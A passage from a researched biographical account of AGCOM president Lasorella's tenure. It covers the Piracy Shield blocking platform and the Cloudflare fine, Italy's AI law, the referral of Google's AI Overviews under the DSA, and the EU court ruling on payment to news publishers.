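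Before the European elections of June 2024, ERGA ran a campaign with the Commission to warn voters about disinformation. It appeared in all the EU's languages, on the main public broadcasters of 16 countries and on the big platforms. Lasorella reported more than 240 million contacts and about 80 million views, though these figures don't show whether the campaign made people harder to mislead.

### Piracy Shield

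Law 93 of 14 July 2023 gave AGCOM the power to block pirate streams of live events while the events are under way, since blocking a stream the day after a football match is of little use to the league that sold the rights. A rights holder first asks AGCOM for a precautionary order. It can then keep reporting new addresses through an automated platform, Piracy Shield, and internet providers must block them within 30 minutes.

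The platform started on 1 February 2024. By 26 May AGCOM had issued 13 orders, and providers had blocked 18,879 domain names and 4,006 IP addresses. That is about 1,760 blocks per order, so rights holders' reports trigger far more blocks than AGCOM's individual decisions do.

In July 2024 Lasorella called the Piracy Shield platform a first attempt that had substantially succeeded, considering that nobody in the world had tried such a model before. Italy's football league had donated the software, though AGCOM had put a lot of work and money into adapting it. He also said AGCOM needed to re-engineer the platform as soon as possible to cope with the number of reports and extend it beyond sport.

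By then it had already blocked the wrong targets. Thousands of websites can share one IP address, so blocking the address of one pirate stream can take down all of them. In February 2024, an association of internet providers asked AGCOM for the records of two such cases, according to TorrentFreak's *ISPs Request Records to Show How Piracy Fight Blocked Legitimate Sites*. One involved addresses of Zenlayer, a company that delivers other firms' content, and the other an address of Cloudflare, an American company that protects and speeds up many websites.

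The system's best-known error came that October, when it blocked Google Drive, as ANSA reported in *Anti-piracy shield halts Google Drive* (2024). TorrentFreak's *Piracy Shield Crisis Erupts as AGCOM Board Member Slams Huge Toll* attributes the mistaken report to DAZN, a sports streaming service. AGCOM put part of the blame on Google, arguing that fuller cooperation by the company against piracy would have prevented the problem, according to TorrentFreak's *Google Victim Blamed For Piracy Shield Blunder, Warning Over Infiltration Risk*. That may be true, but it does not explain why one company's mistake could cut off a service that much of the country uses.

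Outsiders have had trouble finding out how common such errors are. *An Italian case study* (2025), an article on the website of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, reports that AGCOM refused repeated requests for the full list of blocked addresses and offered only a tool for checking them one at a time. The study had to start from a leaked copy of the list.

Cloudflare refused to register with Piracy Shield. On 18 February 2025 AGCOM ordered it to stop its systems from directing users to the reported domains and addresses. Cloudflare did not comply, and on 29 December 2025 the Council voted by majority to fine it 14,247,698.56 euros. Elisa Giomi cast the only vote against, according to Neowin's *Italy hits Cloudflare with €14 million fine over Piracy Shield non-compliance*, so Lasorella did not oppose the fine. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, responded by threatening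 to withdraw at least partly from Italy and to stop helping with cybersecurity for the coming Winter Olympics, as TorrentFreak reported in *Italy Fines Cloudflare €14 Million for Refusing to Block Pirate Sites*.

Two Cloudflare employees, Nemeroff and Terrell, set out the company's case in *Standing up for the open Internet*. They object that private companies decide what to block, that no judge reviews it first, and that a website's owner cannot contest a block before it takes effect. They say that the Google Drive block lasted more than 12 hours, and cite a University of Twente study which found that the system often blocks legitimate sites for months. They also report that the European Commission criticised the lack of oversight in a June 2025 letter, and that an Italian court ordered AGCOM in December 2025 to show Cloudflare the records behind the blocks. AGCOM offered to let the company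 inspect some of the records under supervision at an office in Naples.

The two sides also disagree about how to calculate the fine, which the law limits to 2% of revenue. Cloudflare says this means revenue in Italy, which would limit the fine to about 140,000 euros. AGCOM used worldwide revenue and, according to TorrentFreak's *Cloudflare Challenges Legality of Italy's "Piracy Shield", Appeals €14 Million Fine*, noted that it had stayed below the 2% limit.

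So far the courts have sided with AGCOM on the main questions. In judgment 13201/2026 the regional administrative court of Lazio dismissed Cloudflare's actions against both the order and the fine. Digital Policy Alert's *Administrative court dismissed Cloudflare's appeal and confirmed EUR 14.25 million fine* (2026) dates the ruling to 24 June 2026, while the press reported it on 17 July. The court rejected Cloudflare's argument that, because its legal seat is in Portugal, only the Portuguese authorities could give it orders. This argument relied on the country-of-origin principle, which Lasorella had criticised in 2021. Punto Informatico's *Prima vittoria di AGCOM* lists Cloudflare's other grounds, including the lack of a prior hearing, AGCOM's failure to check the reports it received, and disproportionate harm to free expression.

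Massimiliano Capitanio, a Council member since 2020, said the judgment confirmed the legitimacy of Piracy Shield. Cloudflare called it deeply disappointing and announced an appeal to the Council of State, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Piracy Shield*. Blocking has continued in the meantime. By October 2026, more than 121,000 domain names and 20,000 IP addresses had been blocked, according to Zazoom's *Piracy Shield come è cambiata la lotta alla pirateria online in Italia* (2026), up from about 65,000 and 14,000 at the time of the fine.

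## Artificial intelligence, platforms and the press, 2025 and 2026

On 6 May 2025 Lasorella returned to the Chamber to give evidence on a government bill on artificial intelligence that the Senate had already passed. The bill supplemented the AI Act, an EU regulation, and named two government agencies as the main bodies that would enforce it in Italy: AgID, which promotes digital technology in the public sector, and ACN, which handles cybersecurity.

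The committees' hearings on the bill that day were informal, and the Camera dei deputati bulletin lists little more than the organisations' names and the times for such hearings. *Audizione del 6 maggio 2025* (2025), a summary by AssoSoftware, a trade association of software companies, covers what Lasorella said and how he answered two deputies.

Lasorella wanted the law to link AGCOM's work to that of the new AI authorities, because AI affects fields that AGCOM already regulates. He said that he was not claiming general authority over AI for AGCOM. He discussed platforms first and called the DSA and the AI Act complementary, because the DSA deals with the services that people use and the AI Act with how AI systems are built. The two overlap on labelling. Article 50 of the AI Act requires anyone who uses AI to create a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial, and Lasorella said that the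 DSA also requires such content to carry a label. A fake video of a politician could therefore involve two authorities, one responsible for whoever made it and the other for the platform that spread it.

Lasorella said AI was changing how broadcasting companies produce and distribute programmes, with consequences for pluralism. An earlier version of the bill would have required AGCOM to write a regulation to help people recognise AI-made content, with specific rules for deepfakes. He pointed out that this clause was no longer in the text.

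Lasorella found the bill's approach to copyright interesting but incomplete. The bill protected works made with the help of AI as long as they resulted from human intellectual effort. It also allowed text and data mining (the automated analysis of large amounts of material) for generative AI, within the limits of existing law. But it left open how much human effort was enough, how anyone would check, and how authors could keep their work out of training data.

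The bill set up a coordination committee in the prime minister's office. The Bank of Italy, Consob (the stock market regulator) and IVASS (the insurance regulator) could attend when the committee discussed their fields, but the bill did not mention AGCOM. Lasorella's main request was for AGCOM to be consulted in the same way. He also wanted the law to define AGCOM's powers more clearly.

Colucci, a deputy from the small centre-right party Noi Moderati, asked whether AgID and ACN, which both answer to the government, were impartial enough to supervise a technology that affects basic rights. Lasorella, who heads an independent authority, said it was not for him to judge. He added only that giving new tasks to a new structure is a great challenge, as AGCOM had learned from its work against piracy.

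### What law 132 gave AGCOM

Parliament passed the bill as law 132 of 23 September 2025. According to the Gazzetta Ufficiale (2025), article 20 puts AgID in charge of the bodies that certify AI systems, while ACN inspects the systems, imposes fines and deals with the EU. The three financial regulators supervise AI in their own sectors. Article 20 mentions AGCOM only in paragraph 4, which preserves its powers as Digital Services Coordinator and those of the data protection authority.

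Lasorella had already welcomed the clause on AGCOM in July, while the bill was back in the Senate, as usefully clarifying who does what. The clause should help AGCOM if another authority claims that AI on a platform is outside AGCOM's remit. But it does not let AGCOM check whether an AI system complies with the AI Act.

Lasorella did not get his seat on the coordination committee. Its members are the heads of AgID, ACN and the government's digital department, and the final text still provides only for the financial regulators to join them. The law requires AgID and ACN to cooperate with the other independent authorities but does not specify how.

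The law also gave the government twelve months to write the detailed rules and required it to ask the data protection authority, but not AGCOM, for an opinion. The government sent Parliament a draft on 3 July 2026. The draft, Senato della Repubblica's *Schema di decreto legislativo recante adeguamento della normativa nazionale* (2026), again leaves AGCOM off the list of authorities that supervise AI systems. The Chamber's committees gave a favourable opinion on 29 July, according to *Intelligenza artificiale* (2026), a note from the builders' association ANCE.

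### Television loses first place

On 16 July 2025 Lasorella presented AGCOM's annual report in the Senate. To show how much had changed, he cited the share of adults who got their news from television, which had fallen from 67.4% in 2019 to 46.5%, while 52.4% used the internet. In the speech, published in AGCOM's *Relazione annuale 2025 sull'attività svolta e sui programmi di lavoro* (2025), he called this a "change of paradigm" but warned against relying on a single number. Italians still considered television, radio and newspapers more reliable than social networks and platforms.

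Advertisers had also moved to the platforms, whose advertising revenue in Italy rose from almost 2 billion euros in 2016 to about 7 billion in 2023. Antonio Marano, president of the broadcasters' association, responded the same day by asking Parliament to "rebalance the market" (Confindustria Radio Televisioni, 2025). His members would benefit from that, but the figures support his complaint that they are losing advertising revenue.

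Lasorella ended by arguing that all the new rules could prove useless unless people learned to check what they read online and put it in context. AGCOM had started a "digital licence" course for school students in 2024. By July 2026 the course was in its second year, and about 30,000 students had taken part.

### Google's AI answers

Google brought AI Overviews to Italy in March 2025. The feature places a short summary above the usual list of links. Google's Gemini model writes the summary from relevant pages retrieved from the company's search index and includes references to some of them. A related feature, AI Mode, lets people search by having a conversation.

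In October 2025 FIEG, the federation of Italian newspaper publishers, asked AGCOM to intervene urgently over Google's AI summaries. According to AGCOM's *Delibera n. 104/26/CONS* (2026), FIEG argued that a search engine should send readers to the sites that produce the news, not replace them. It said that fewer visits mean less advertising revenue, and that small publishers depend most on search traffic. It also objected that the summaries can contain errors readers cannot easily check, and that it is unclear how Google selects the sources. FIEG added that publishers cannot realistically opt out, because those who refuse to let the AI use their articles risk disappearing from ordinary search results too.

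Google told AGCOM in January 2026 that the regulator had no power to demand much of the information it had requested, but answered anyway "in a spirit of loyal cooperation". It said that AI Overviews and AI Mode were parts of its search engine, not separate services, and used the same ranking systems. It added that they did not appear for every search and that their links continued to bring publishers valuable traffic. Google had also started a pilot programme of commercial partnerships with some news publishers in December 2025.

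In February, more than two months before the Council voted, Lasorella said that AGCOM was about to report the matter to the European Commission, as Il Sole 24 Ore later wrote. He also warned that people might stop reading newspapers, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Google's Ai and the use of newspaper content*. Diego Ciulli, Google's head of government affairs in Italy, replied that he did not expect the two features to have that effect, and that it would be worrying if they did.

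The Council approved the referral on 29 April 2026, with Lasorella as rapporteur. Elisa Giomi, who had also opposed the Cloudflare fine, voted against it, according to *AGCOM vs Google, the clash over the use of AI in search*, on the technology site GizChina. Germany's coordinator had already sent Brussels a similar request.

AGCOM asked the Commission to examine the two features under three articles of the DSA. Article 27 requires platforms to explain how their recommendation systems choose content, and articles 34 and 35 require the largest services to assess and reduce systemic risks. The Council found that Google's answers did not fully resolve the concerns about pluralism. It noted that users get AI Overviews without choosing to, and that publishers with small audiences could drop out of the summaries, along with their minority views.

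The coordinator needs only "reason to suspect" a breach to make a referral, and the Commission then decides whether to investigate, so the referral does not establish that Google broke the law. The evidence on traffic came from the complainants. According to the decision, data from FIEG and from FISC, the federation of Catholic weeklies, prove that the summaries make readers significantly less likely to visit the original sites, but the body of the decision gives no figures. The effect is plausible, since a reader who already has the answer has less reason to click, but it is much harder to tell how much Italian publishers have lost.

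In an interview with Il Sole 24 Ore, Lasorella acknowledged the risk to publishers' business but said the issue also concerned pluralism and the possibility of influencing public debate. This distinction is important to AGCOM's case because the DSA requires the largest services to deal with risks to media pluralism, but does not exist to protect newspapers' income.

### Payment to publishers

AGCOM has more direct power over what platforms pay for news. A 2019 EU directive gave press publishers the right to authorise or forbid internet companies to use their articles online. Under the Italian law that applies it, a publisher and a platform first try to agree on fair compensation. If they fail, either can ask AGCOM to set the amount under criteria it adopted in January 2023.

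Meta challenged AGCOM's regulation before the Lazio administrative court, which asked the EU Court of Justice whether the Italian rules complied with EU law. France, Belgium and Denmark supported Italy. AGCOM kept applying the regulation in the meantime, and in the year to July 2025 it decided one case involving a search engine and one involving a social media platform.

The Court ruled on 12 May 2026, in case C-797/23, and Lasorella explained the judgment in his annual speech two months later. The Court accepted that publishers may have a right to fair compensation and that an independent authority may set the amount when the parties disagree. It also accepted that platforms must open negotiations with publishers, must not make the publishers' content less visible in search results during the talks, and must hand over the information needed to calculate the payment. According to Lasorella,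 the judges thought these duties struck a fair balance between the freedom to do business and intellectual property, and helped to preserve pluralism.

The ban on reducing visibility probably matters most in practice. Publishers that depend on a platform for readers can hardly negotiate if the platform can hide their articles until they give in. The duty to share data also helps publishers negotiate, since only the platform knows how much it earns from the news.

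Lasorella hoped that the Italian model could "probably" serve as a starting point for rules on generative AI, but the ruling does not settle whether it can. In May 2026, the Court of Justice was still considering the separate question of whether AI companies may train their models on publishers' articles under the exception for text and data mining. AGCOM's *Delibera n. 127/26/CONS* (2026) notes that national courts have disagreed. In a case between OpenAI and GEMA, a German collecting society, a Munich court held that training can involve copying because the models had memorised protected texts.

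With that decision, on 27 May, the Council set up a working group of platforms and publishers. Its subjects include transparency and fair payment when AI systems use journalism, how publishers can opt out, how platforms select news, and disinformation made with AI. Google, FIEG and FISC had all asked to take part, although Google had disputed AGCOM's power to question it in January.

The group relies on voluntary agreement. Lasorella called this a pragmatic approach that might produce partial solutions, and acknowledged that most of the legal powers in this area are European. AGCOM reserved the right to adopt its own measures in light of the group's work. The Council must receive a progress report at least every six months. The group's first meeting was due on 15 July 2026, the day after Lasorella's speech.

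Publishers have little time for a long negotiation. In 2025 Italian dailies sold 1.2 million printed copies a day, 9.3% fewer than the year before, and their publishers' revenue fell by 7.9%. Public money now makes up almost 10% of that revenue.

### The speech of July 2026

Lasorella presented his next annual report on 14 July 2026, in the Chamber's hall for parliamentary groups. His main argument was about how to protect pluralism online. Television airtime is limited, so the law reserves some of it for different parties. The internet can hold almost unlimited content, so reserving space there would achieve little. What people see online depends on algorithms that select content and can use personal profiles to target it. In his view, protecting voters' freedom to form an opinion therefore requires transparency about how algorithms select what to make visible and who pays for that visibility.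 He cited the jurist Gustavo Zagrebelsky's warning that citizens' opinions could become a "dependent variable" of algorithmic choices.

This extends the point he made to the Rai committee in 2021, that counting minutes is not enough. But transparency is a weaker guarantee than reserved airtime, because a platform could explain why it shows a user only one side of an argument and still go on doing so. Lasorella briefly mentioned a stronger remedy, known as "prominence". AGCOM already has prominence rules that make services of general interest easy to find on television sets, and he said European policymakers were considering the same approach in other areas. He did not say whether he wanted platforms to give prominence to reliable news.

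Lasorella acknowledged that AGCOM can achieve little for individual users under the Digital Services Act. In 2025 it received about 170 complaints, mostly from people who thought a platform had penalised them unfairly or had not explained its decision properly. All the complaints AGCOM could consider were about platforms established outside Italy, so it had to forward those that met the conditions to the coordinators in other countries. He said this almost never led to a significant result.

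Near the end he returned to AI and described a shift from search engines to "answer engines". Besides newspapers' loss of traffic and income, he saw a risk that giving readers a single answer in place of several sources can narrow the range of voices in public debate. Even if Google paid every newspaper it used, readers would still see one version of the story, generated by one company's model.

Lasorella also quoted the first report of AGCOM's committee of experts on AI, an advisory group of outside members that the Council set up in January 2024. According to the report, independent authorities now work in a digital environment where inequalities of power, information and capacity have multiplied "exponentially". The second part of the committee's work, also published by AGCOM, includes a chapter by G. de Minico on AGCOM's powers where the DSA and the AI Act overlap. Lasorella had raised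 this question with the deputies in May 2025, and law 132 had only partly settled it.

He closed by saying that AGCOM should help to build a "new digital social contract" that makes the most of technology while controlling its risks with proportionate tools that respect fundamental rights. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *AI* used the phrase for its headline. Lasorella attached no new proposal to the phrase, so it is better read as describing his general approach. The practical steps in the speech were the referral of Google and the working group with publishers.

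Lasorella was more cautious about the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA), which had applied in full since August 2025. Among other things, it protects journalists from spyware, requires media companies to disclose who owns them and sets rules for public broadcasters. In 2025 he said that Italy already had most of what the EMFA required on media mergers and audience measurement, but that other provisions needed action by Parliament and the government. In 2026, eleven months after the EMFA took full effect, he said that it raised questions about the independence and state funding of public broadcasting. He did not say whether Italy's rules for Rai met the standard.

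Lasorella expressed concern about the crisis in the parliamentary committee that oversees Rai. AGCOM needs to work with the committee on the *par condicio*. He hoped the parties would resolve the crisis through dialogue but did not say who was responsible, even though AGCOM has a legal duty to protect pluralism. This restraint was in keeping with his years as a parliamentary official.

Vita (2026), a regular critic, called the report "beautiful" in *Agcom, dal mondo reale a quello artificiale*, but he was much less kind about the occasion. The embraces and vigorous handshakes reminded him of a ball for the nobility, and he sensed complicity between the people who run the various sectors, who treated conflict as a relic of the past.

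### Networks, nuisance calls and BEREC

Much of AGCOM's work in these years had little to do with AI. TIM, the former telephone monopoly, separated from its fixed network in July 2024, and AGCOM had to decide how to regulate its new owner, FiberCop. In 2026 AGCOM classified FiberCop as a wholesale-only operator, which sells access to other companies and not to the public. It lifted advance regulation in areas with enough competition. Elsewhere, FiberCop must give other companies access without discrimination, at fair and reasonable prices.

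AGCOM also required telephone companies to block calls from abroad that falsely display an Italian number. Between 19 November and 31 December 2025, the companies blocked more than 90 million calls showing Italian mobile numbers and more than 30 million showing Italian landline or otherwise irregular numbers. Lasorella said that by July 2026 most complaints concerned calls that started in Italy, where callers are easier to trace.

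One of his older requests succeeded too. The 2026 budget law replaced AGCOM's nine levies with a single system.

In 2026 Lasorella became vice-chair of BEREC. In January the Commission had proposed the Digital Networks Act, a regulation that would bring together the EU's telecommunications rules, and AGCOM coordinated BEREC's analysis of it. Lasorella supported the general approach but had reservations about how it would divide power between the EU and national regulators.
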